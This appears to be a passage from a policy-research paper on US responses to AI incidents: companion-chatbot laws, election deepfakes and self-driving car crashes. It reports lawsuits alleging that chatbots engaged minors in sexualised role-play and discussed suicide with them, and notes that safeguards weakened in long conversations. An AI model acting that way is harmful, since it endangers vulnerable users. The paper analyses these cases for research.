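In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026), the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson compare the resulting laws. Only those in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect when the paper appeared. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027. Four of the twelve states have Republican-controlled governments or legislatures. That is more than one would expect from the study by Denford and colleagues, which found few AI bills in Republican-leaning states. Child safety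 may attract legislators who would otherwise not try to regulate AI.

The laws' wording suggests a good deal of copying. SB 243 defines a companion chatbot partly as one with "anthropomorphic features" that can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions", and most of the twelve laws use similar limits. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska instead cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", a phrase that five legislatures are unlikely to have arrived at independently. The Future of Privacy Forum had suggested beforehand, in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, that SB 243 might shape other states' laws.

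If a dozen states adapt two or three texts, a researcher can't treat their laws as a dozen separate responses to a death. The first law may be a response to the death, while the later ones also depend on a draft being available. With bills moving in 37 states, at least one was likely to become law in the spring of 2026 whatever was in the news.

State attorneys general coordinated more openly. On 14 October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI separately under consumer protection laws, using the same outside lawyers and large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, which were among the eight states, had already passed laws on companion chatbots that were not yet in effect.

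These suits came almost 14 months after the Raines', so existing law did not produce a quick response here. They also followed an August settlement in which Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over claims by California and 28 other states that it had designed its products to addict children. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the settlement may have encouraged the attorneys general, and many of the new claims resemble the ones against Meta.

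### What the laws require

All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. All except Rhode Island's law and New York's 2025 law also add protections for minors, which generally include blocking sexual content, discouraging emotional dependence and giving parents some control. Most of these protections apply when the company knows or has reason to know that a user is a minor, but Colorado and Georgia also require companies to estimate users' ages in some circumstances.

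Requiring chatbots to disclose that they aren't human doesn't address the two cases well. A reminder every three hours would have told Setzer something he already knew. Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* in October 2024 that Setzer knew his chatbot wasn't a person, and that a notice above every conversation said the characters' words were made up.

A crisis protocol fits the Setzer allegations better, since Garcia says Setzer told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts. But a rule that required only referrals would have changed little in the Raine case if OpenAI is right that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. The laws in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon go further by requiring companies to escalate their response when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, companies must base that escalated response on clinical best practice.

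SB 243 also has a gap on sexual content. It requires companies to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit images or stating that a minor should engage in sexual conduct. The sexualised role-play that Garcia describes was in text, and much of it might fall outside both categories.

The later laws match the allegations more closely, which is consistent with their drafters having read the lawsuits. Newsom signed SB 1119, named after Raine, on 10 September 2026 as one of 13 bills on children and technology. It sets time limits for minors and requires chatbot companies to alert parents when they detect a threat of self-harm, a requirement that corresponds closely to the Raines' complaint. Companies could face liability if they fail to act, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

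OpenAI supported SB 1119. It had already introduced parental controls and distress alerts in the weeks after the Raine suit, so the law partly requires its competitors to adopt measures that OpenAI already had. That may explain some of the company's support, though it also has an interest in preventing deaths and further lawsuits.

California's September laws also brought back independent audits, a year after legislators had removed them from SB 243. This supports Kingdon's idea that a defeated proposal can return in the next policy window. Padilla moved to strengthen SB 243 even sooner, with a bill that had its first hearing on 13 January 2026, twelve days after SB 243 took effect (California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300* (2026)).

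New York's second law bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" in conversations with minors, including flattery, sexually explicit material, encouragement of secrecy, and suggestions that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. The state's attorney general can seek damages or have the chatbot shut down (ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026)). The law prohibits these features, not all companion chatbots for minors, although Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) describes it as a complete ban. These provisions, enacted two years after Garcia's suit, come closest to what she alleged.

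The legislature passed the bill in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, six days before an election in which she was a candidate. The election explains that date at least as well as any news about chatbots does.

### How common is the harm?

Nobody has a reliable count of the deaths that chatbots have contributed to. The best-known related figure is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people a week.

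The estimate includes adults, and it counts people in distress rather than people harmed by a chatbot, which may have helped some of them. Suicidal thoughts are also common among teenagers. In a US government survey in 2023, one in five high school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the previous year. Many people who are already suicidal will therefore talk to any product this popular, and some of them will die by suicide whatever it tells them. Twelve lawsuits can't show how often the chatbot changed the outcome.

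There is little evidence yet on whether the required measures work. Nine of the twelve laws have not taken effect, and companies don't have to file their first annual reports under SB 243 until July 2027. Those reports may be of limited use to researchers because California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the enacted text, requires companies to report the number of crisis referrals. The April 2025 version of the bill would instead have required them to report how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide, which is close to what the families allege.

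Tests of chatbots' answers are more encouraging but measure something narrower. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated model met the company's standards in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent. Researchers led by Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND asked three leading chatbots each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times. The chatbots generally handled the most and least dangerous questions as clinicians would want, but were inconsistent on those in between.

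McBain's study tested chatbots with single questions, whereas both families describe conversations over months. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. A chatbot could therefore pass a short test and still fail in the situation that the laws are supposed to address.

### Objections and replies

Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, thinks legislators are repeating the mistakes of social media regulation. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Ambrose warns against "moral panic" and argues that age checks and blanket bans are ineffective and cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose expects differing state laws to complicate compliance while doing little to protect children.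 Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

The complaint about differing laws is only partly convincing, because the twelve laws share a core of disclosure and crisis protocols that a company could adopt everywhere. The differences matter more outside that core. Connecticut, for instance, forbids offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions, a much harder standard to meet than taking reasonable precautions.

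Supporters of legislation answer those who prefer industry standards by pointing to social media. Senator Blumenthal said at the committee vote that he was "done with 'trust us'", according to remarks published by his office. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of SB 1119's authors, said cribs and car seats have to be safe and asked why technology for children should be different. Her comparison supports having some standard, though makers can test a crib before selling it far more thoroughly than anyone can test a chatbot's future conversations.

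Civil-liberties groups are more concerned about speech and privacy. Some call the GUARD Act's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum sees a similar problem in New York, where several prohibited features are loosely worded or undefined. For example, a chatbot that congratulates a child on finishing their homework might count as flattering them.

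The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed SB 243 on constitutional grounds, arguing that requiring a protocol about suicide regulates speech by its content. It said courts should therefore apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling public interest and a narrowly written rule. It accepted that preventing suicide is probably a compelling interest, but thought the required "protocol" was too vague. It also objected to the bill's limits on engagement tactics; legislators later removed those limits.

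Chatbot laws such as SB 243 risk defeat in court. When California's legislators were debating the bill, judges had already blocked two of the state's laws on children's use of the internet, including the one on addictive feeds. However, the federal judge in Garcia's case, Anne Conway, declined in May 2025 to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output counts as speech. The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could consider the question.

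## Election deepfakes: from the New Hampshire robocall to the 2026 midterms

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in a voice like President Biden's. It used a Biden catchphrase, "What a bunch of malarkey", and told them to save their vote for November. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer) reports that prosecutors alleged the message implied that people who voted in the primary could not vote in the general election. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording, which used an AI-generated voice.

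Kramer later told reporters that he wanted to warn people about AI and prompt regulation. He had an obvious reason to present himself that way once he was caught. But if his account is true, he staged the failure partly to get the response that followed.

### Why the ruling took 18 days

New Hampshire's attorney general announced an investigation the next day. On 31 January the chairwoman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks and broadcasters, proposed using the agency's existing authority against AI-generated voices in robocalls, according to the law firm Brownstein's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Calls Subject to TCPA*. The commissioners adopted a ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), on 2 February and released it on 8 February.

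The FCC could act so quickly because it did not write a new rule. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 already restricted calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", and the ruling confirmed that AI voices count as artificial. The agency had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in mid-November 2023, more than two months before the fake Biden call, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A lawyers' note on JD Supra adds that the FCC had suggested the same reading of the statute when it opened that inquiry. The robocall probably affected the ruling's timing more than its content.

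AI voices in robocalls remain legal subject to restrictions, as the law firm Wiley explained in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), although the FCC announced that its ruling had made them illegal. Mainly, callers usually need the recipient's consent. The ruling does not address elections or the impersonation of candidates.

The ruling also added little to the law on the original incident, because Kramer's message was a recording and the words "or prerecorded" probably already covered it, however the voice was produced. The ruling matters more for AI systems that hold live conversations, because a caller using one might otherwise have argued that its voice was neither artificial nor prerecorded.

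However, the FCC's interpretation may not bind the courts. In a June 2025 case about junk faxes, the Supreme Court decided that judges in private lawsuits do not have to accept the FCC's reading of the same Act.

### What happened to the caller

In May 2024 New Hampshire charged Kramer with felony voter suppression and misdemeanour impersonation of a candidate (New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024)). The FCC fined him $6 million that September. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every criminal charge, although he admitted creating the calls, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

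Juries don't explain their verdicts, but the defence had argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it, and that Biden was not a candidate, because his name was not on the ballot. Neither argument involved AI, so a statute on deepfakes might not have changed the outcome.

The League of Women Voters, a non-partisan voting-rights group, had more success with a civil suit against Kramer and three companies involved in the calls. It sued under the Voting Rights Act, the 1991 robocall statute and state election law. In a consent judgment, two of the companies acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters" (League of Women Voters, 2025). All three companies settled, and a court order against Kramer then ended the case, according to the League. Existing law produced a fine, settlements and a court order, but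 no conviction.

### The Federal Election Commission's refusal

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, had been considering AI longer than the FCC had. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, petitioned it in 2023 to write a rule on deceptive deepfakes in campaign ads. The commission declined to write one in September 2024, eight months after the robocall and less than two months before the presidential election.

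The Federal Election Commission (FEC) issued an interpretation instead of a new rule. Federal law already forbids candidates and their agents to fraudulently misrepresent themselves as speaking for an opponent, and the commission confirmed that this applies whatever technology they use. Its chairman, Sean Cooksey, had argued that a broader rule would exceed the FEC's authority and that it should wait for Congress. New rules are also difficult to pass because they need four votes and no party may hold more than three of the six seats.

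The FCC and the FEC both confirmed that an old statute covered AI, yet the FCC got credit for a ban and the FEC got criticism for doing nothing. The statutes differ more than the responses did. The FCC's applies to almost anyone who makes robocalls, while the FEC's ban on misrepresentation is aimed at candidates and their agents, and would probably not cover an independent group that makes a deepfake of a candidate it dislikes.

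The FCC also proposed in 2024 that broadcasters disclose AI-generated content in political ads, but that proposal did not become a rule.

### State laws before and after 2024

Texas and California passed the first state laws on election deepfakes in 2019, when there had been few damaging examples. Minnesota, Washington and Michigan followed in 2023. By the November 2024 election, about 20 states had such laws. The total was 28 in 2026, according to a Public Citizen organiser quoted in The Express Tribune (2026), and most of these laws require disclosure instead of banning deepfakes.

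States passed about 15 laws on election deepfakes in 2024, after five in the previous five years. The robocall may well have helped some of them pass, but the totals aren't enough to determine how many. 2024 was also the first presidential election year since ChatGPT's release, and legislators had been hearing warnings about AI and elections for months. The robocall came in January, when most legislatures were starting their sessions, so many laws would have followed within six months in any case. About eight more states acted after the election without a comparable scandal.

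The sequence is clearer in California, where the governor publicly linked one law to a different deepfake. On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical political videos, posted a mock campaign ad in which an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". It spread widely on X. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it, and on 17 September he signed AB 2839 and announced in a post that he had made this kind of content illegal (Engadget's *Judge blocks new California law barring distribution of election-related AI deepfakes*).

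The lag was 53 days, and the governor linked the law to the video. However, the video can't have prompted the bill, because legislators had introduced it in February (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The robocall shortly before that might have inspired it, but California's annual deadline for new bills also falls in February.

However, the video may have influenced the law's wording. Kohls's lawyers claim that the legislature worked with Newsom's office to replace an exception for satire and parody with a labeling requirement (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024)). They are not neutral, and their account doesn't establish that the video prompted the change. If it did, the spike in attention made the law harder to defend.

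### California's laws in court

Kohls sued within minutes of the signing. On 2 October, 15 days after the signing and a month before the election, Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839. He struck it down in August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court, E.D. California, 2025).

AB 2839 let anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content sue for damages. Mendez found that it discriminated in three ways. It applied only to certain subjects, such as candidates and voting machines. It punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. It also allowed candidates to post labeled deepfakes of themselves, while other people faced stricter rules. The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny under the First Amendment.

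Mendez accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes was a compelling interest, but thought the state could do so less restrictively by relying on fact-checking and on people rebutting false speech. He also found the law too vague, since whether a satirical video hurts a candidate depends on who watches it. When he asked whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, the state's lawyer took no position. The governor had presented the law as a response to that video, so it is doubtful whether the law covered even the failure he had in mind.

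The order protects only the three plaintiffs from enforcement of the law: Kohls, the satirical site The Babylon Bee, and a lawyer who posts political humour. California could in theory still enforce it against others, though they would cite the ruling in their defence.

A companion law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. Mendez struck it down too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He relied on Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and did not rule on the free-speech arguments (Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*). MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that California appealed and that X, Rumble (a video platform) and others asked the appeals court to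 keep the law blocked.

Minnesota's law has lasted longer, even though it makes sharing some election deepfakes a crime. In February 2026 a federal appeals court denied a request by Kohls and a state legislator to block it (MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026)). Another judge rejected X's Section 230 argument because the company had not shown it was likely to break the law (MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). Neither decision settles whether the law is constitutional, because the challengers lost by failing to show that they needed emergency relief or had the right to make a particular claim.

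Sexual deepfake laws are probably easier to defend than political ones. When xAI sued over Minnesota's nudification ban, a guest on MPR News (2026) noted that California, by contrast, had tried to regulate political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly.

An election law limited to falsehoods about the mechanics of voting might also be safer in court than one covering anything likely to hurt a candidate's chances. Jeff Kosseff, a legal scholar, told the reporter Ashley Belanger that the Supreme Court has suggested governments could regulate such falsehoods. The New Hampshire robocall arguably contained one, that voting in January would use up a person's vote in November.

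### How much harm did deepfakes do in 2024?

The New Hampshire robocall had less measurable effect than many people had feared. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate. Some voters may have stayed home because of the call, but nobody has shown that it noticeably changed turnout.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 examples of AI use that the magazine *Wired* had collected from elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in about half of them, including some in which campaigns had used AI to translate a candidate's speech. For the deceptive examples, they judged that someone could have made similar content cheaply without AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London counted 27 viral AI fakes across the British, French and European Parliament elections that year and found no evidence that they had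 affected the results. Meta, which has an interest in a low figure, reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers identified during major elections.

These studies are better at counting deepfakes than at measuring their effects. Collections based on news reports, like incident databases, miss deepfakes the press didn't cover, and an overall election result is a poor guide to whether a fake changed a few thousand votes. Still, people in 2024 were clearly reacting more to what deepfakes might do than to what they had done. Most states with election deepfake laws passed them before political campaigns were using AI on any significant scale.

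### The 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. Its counts for 2026 were on a different scale:

| Date of count | Ads identified | Spending on them | Ads without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | About $20 million | – |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
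| 11 October | 220 | More than $137 million | More than 70% |

The first figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and a later summary, the September figures from its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), and the October figures from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported after the election that the total had reached $187 million and that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

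These totals measure how much sponsors paid to run the ads, and many of the ads were not deepfakes. Some used AI for a shot of a handshake that would once have been stock footage. The researchers found ads partly by following news reports and looking for disclaimers, so they consider their totals too low. They concentrated on deepfakes in May but were looking for AI visuals in general by September. That change probably accounts for some of the increase from $50,000 to $187 million, but no plausible change of method could account for all of it.

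Some of the ads were the kind legislators had worried about in 2024. In the Texas Senate race, an ad for the Republican Ken Paxton showed an AI version of the Democrat James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. The group Citizens for Sanity posted six more AI ads mocking Talarico, according to PolitiFact. The OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026) lists the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee among the users of deepfakes. Democrats also used AI in Texas.

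Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, warned that such ads can influence voters who know they are fake and may lead others to stop believing anything. Both effects are plausible, but the spending figures don't measure them.

The ads got a good deal of national coverage. The *New York Times* reported the October count (Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026)), and PBS News' *Campaigns spend big to sway voters with increasingly personal attack ads* (2026) discussed artificial attacks eight days before the vote. This coverage doesn't show how many people noticed the ads. No single ad seems to have become as famous as the Biden robocall, and a rising total is not the sudden event that Birkland's definition requires. The coverage also had to compete with other election news in the last weeks of the campaign.

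There is no sign yet of a new rule in response, but that is weak evidence because only a month has passed since the election and most state legislatures don't meet again until January. Passing a rule may also be politically harder than in 2024. Hardly any campaigns used AI in their ads then, so a restriction had little effect on them, whereas now it would take away something they have spent heavily on. Republicans, who sponsored most of the ads, controlled both chambers of Congress throughout the campaign. Talarico, a state legislator, said he had already tried to ban deepfakes through legislation.

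### Laws on paper and laws in use

About 70 percent of the identified ads carried no disclosure, even though 28 states regulate AI in political ads. Many of these ads were probably legal, because there is no federal requirement, 22 states had no law, and the existing laws differ in which uses of AI they cover and when they apply. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026) attribute many of the missing disclosures to this patchwork.

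Texas's 2019 law on election deepfakes covers only videos published within 30 days of an election. On 21 January 2026, Senator John Cornyn posted an AI video depicting Wesley Hunt, a Republican rival, as a "show dog", without disclosing the use of AI (The Texas Tribune (2026)). The primary was on 3 March, so the video came out 11 days too early for the law to apply, even if an obvious caricature counted as a deepfake. To measure compliance properly, a researcher would have to check each ad against the law of the state where it ran.

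Oregon's secretary of state's office is investigating Jonathan Lockwood, who posted a series of AI videos while seeking the Republican nomination for a seat in Congress. In July, OPB (2026) described him as a test case for the state's two-year-old disclosure law. He had already lost the primary by then, so a penalty can't correct what voters saw before they voted, though it might deter other candidates.

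Delay is a particular problem for election rules because a deepfake can only influence a vote before it is cast. Kramer was acquitted almost 17 months after the New Hampshire primary, and AB 2839 was in force for only 15 days before a judge blocked it. A study that counted each state's law as a successful response to the 2024 deepfakes would include one that courts had blocked before its first general election and others that nobody had yet enforced.

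## Self-driving car crashes

Governments regulated cars long before cars used AI. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and can order recalls, while states decide who may drive on their roads. Officials can use these existing powers to respond to a self-driving car crash within days. New rules may loosen existing requirements, because many of these assume a human driver and the industry wants them changed.

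### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Laing described the crash in the *Detroit News* as probably the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle. Fortune (2018) reported that the car's sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, but the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. Uber had set automatic emergency braking to stay off while the computer was driving and relied on a human operator to step in. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, found that the operator had been looking at her phone until about one second before the impact.

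Surveys by the motoring organisation AAA give a rough idea of the public reaction. The share of American drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent by April 2018. The surveys measured fear rather than attention, and a fatal Tesla crash five days after Herzberg's death may account for some of the rise.

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. The order applied only to Uber, which had already stopped all its tests, so it changed little at first. Waymo, now the largest American robotaxi operator, kept driving near Phoenix and opened a paid service there in December.

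One of the NTSB's six recommendations in 2019 was that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, and that NHTSA review each assessment (ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*). NHTSA left these assessments voluntary.

### The bill that stalled

Congress was already considering legislation on self-driving cars when Herzberg died. The House had passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote in September 2017, and a Senate committee had unanimously approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, a month later. Both bills would have let companies sell many more cars without manual controls and would have limited the states' power to set their own standards. The full Senate never voted on either bill, and both expired at the end of 2018.

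The crash probably hardened opposition to the Senate bill, but that opposition began earlier. Dianne Feinstein and four other Democratic senators had set out their objections in a letter four days before the crash. Trial lawyers also opposed the bill because it would have let companies force injured passengers into private arbitration.

The stalled bill also shows a problem with counting new rules. The bill would have loosened regulation more than it tightened it. If Herzberg's death helped stop it, public attention affected policy, but a dataset of new rules would show a spike in attention with no response.

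### Tesla and the crash-reporting order

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but a human must supervise it. It is a Level 2 system on the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation. The first widely reported death of an Autopilot user was in Florida in May 2016, when the car drove under a truck trailer crossing the road. NHTSA closed its investigation eight months later without finding a defect.

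Public attention to Autopilot crashes is hard to measure because the crashes were spread over years, and most people who search for "Tesla" are interested in the cars or the shares. The number of special investigations gives some idea of official attention. By June 2021, NHTSA had opened 30 into Tesla crashes in which it suspected driver-assistance software was in use. Ten people had died in those crashes.

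One of the biggest bursts of news coverage came in April 2021, after two men died in a Tesla in Spring, Texas, and police said nobody had been in the driver's seat. The NTSB later concluded the driver had been in his seat. On 29 June, 73 days after the crash, NHTSA ordered 108 companies to report crashes involving automated systems, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. The agency used an existing power to demand information, so it didn't need Congress to pass a law.

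The Texas crash may have sped up NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, but a new administration had also taken office that January. The order covers fully automated vehicles as well as Level 2 systems, so it looks more like a response to a growing technology than to one crash.

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating 11 crashes in which Teslas had hit vehicles or people at emergency scenes. The agency eventually reviewed 956 crashes, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger driver warnings. No federal statute on driver assistance followed, but California passed a law in 2022 against marketing such systems in a way that makes people think the car can drive itself.

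### Why Cruise lost its permits

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her at 18.6 miles an hour and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (Smart Cities Dive).

Cruise (2024) later released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with an unusually direct measure of attention. The company had counted 165 pieces of press coverage and more than 2,500 social media mentions, its largest spike for any incident. The first stories wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the original collision and didn't mention the dragging, which Forbes reported on 6 October. Much of the early attention therefore concerned a different failure from the one regulators later acted on.

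More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by 3 October, when the company briefed the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits. Staff apparently tried to show the DMV the full video over a poor internet connection, but nobody mentioned the dragging. According to a timeline that the software engineer Dan Luu compiled from the investigation, the DMV asked for a more complete video on 10 October, four days after the Forbes story, and received it on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency, though the Forbes story may also have contributed.

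California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. It doesn't rank these reasons. Quinn Emanuel emphasized disclosure and called the suspension the result of a "self-inflicted wound", although it found no proof that employees had meant to mislead anyone. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, which had reason to prefer a communication problem to a dangerous vehicle if they hoped to return to the road. It interviewed no regulators and did not assess the safety of the cars.

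In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, the DMV halved the company's San Francisco fleet but let it keep operating, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). This suggests that a crash alone could lead to a lighter penalty, though the October injuries were far worse.

The October crash also exposed a software defect. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. The safety and disclosure problems overlap because Cruise's briefing left out the dragging, the part of the accident for which its own car was most responsible. The dragging would probably have led to some restriction even if Cruise had disclosed it, but the company's silence made a full suspension much more likely.

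Cruise later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 in a federal criminal case and $112,500 to the state utilities commission over incomplete or misleading reports. NHTSA penalized Cruise for breaking the 2021 reporting order, because the company's first two reports had not mentioned the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

San Francisco had opposed the robotaxi expansion before the crash. The city asked the utilities commission to set safety requirements first, but the commission approved the expansion in August. On the day of the suspension, the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) renewed the city's call to reverse that decision.

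The measures of attention in this table differ too much to compare, but in each case an agency used existing powers before any new law passed.

| Case | Measure of attention | Agency action | Legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Fear of self-driving cars up from 63% to 73% of drivers | Arizona suspended tests after 8 days | Federal bill, already contested, expired |
| Tesla Autopilot, from 2016 | 30 special federal investigations by June 2021 | Reporting order in 2021, large recall in 2023 | California marketing law in 2022, no federal law |
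| Cruise, 2023 | 165 press items, over 2,500 social media mentions | California suspended permits after 22 days | California law on traffic violations and emergencies in 2024 |

### New rules in California and Texas

The 2024 California law AB 1777 was introduced about three months after the Cruise crash. The DMV implemented it in April 2026, almost 31 months after the crash, as part of a wider set of rules. Police can now issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, speed or operating area without suspending it completely (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)).

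These provisions fit the fire-truck collision of August 2023 better than the dragging of a person that October. None deals specifically with a person trapped under a car, although companies must now prepare a "safety case", a structured argument that their hardware, software and operations are safe.

The same rules ended California's ban on driverless vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Trucking companies can now apply for permits, and Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) calls the rules a milestone for them. A simple count would record one new regulation, even though the state both tightened supervision and opened a market.

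A law can easily look like a response to incidents that happened after it was passed. The Texas legislature passed a law on autonomous vehicles in 2025. In June 2026, ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) presented the law alongside two recent incidents, both after its passage, in which a Waymo tried to enter a carpool lane the wrong way and another drove into floodwater.

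### Looser and tighter rules in Washington

In 2026, Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed. It was also criticised because its cars had repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during power cuts had drawn public scrutiny in the city.

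NHTSA responded in July by telling companies to stop their cars from getting in the way of emergency crews. It also plans the first federal standards for how automated vehicles behave on the road, and aims to finish them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)).

NHTSA is further along in removing requirements than in developing a driving standard. In June the agency proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for driverless vehicles. In July it allowed Amazon's Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis without steering wheels over two years, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). By December, NHTSA's head expected final rules for cars without manual controls soon, while the driving standard had only reached pilot tests at junctions (IT之家's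 *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026)). The agency is still enforcing the old rules. In September it began asking why Tesla had certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, without applying for an exemption.

Crash reporting rules have loosened somewhat. Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because the car needed towing. They must still report it if someone died or went to hospital, if an airbag opened, or if the car hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user (Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*). The change probably affects Tesla most, since it accounted for 273 of the 392 Level 2 crashes in the first data release. But the reporting order remained in effect, and NHTSA asked in 2026 to extend it.

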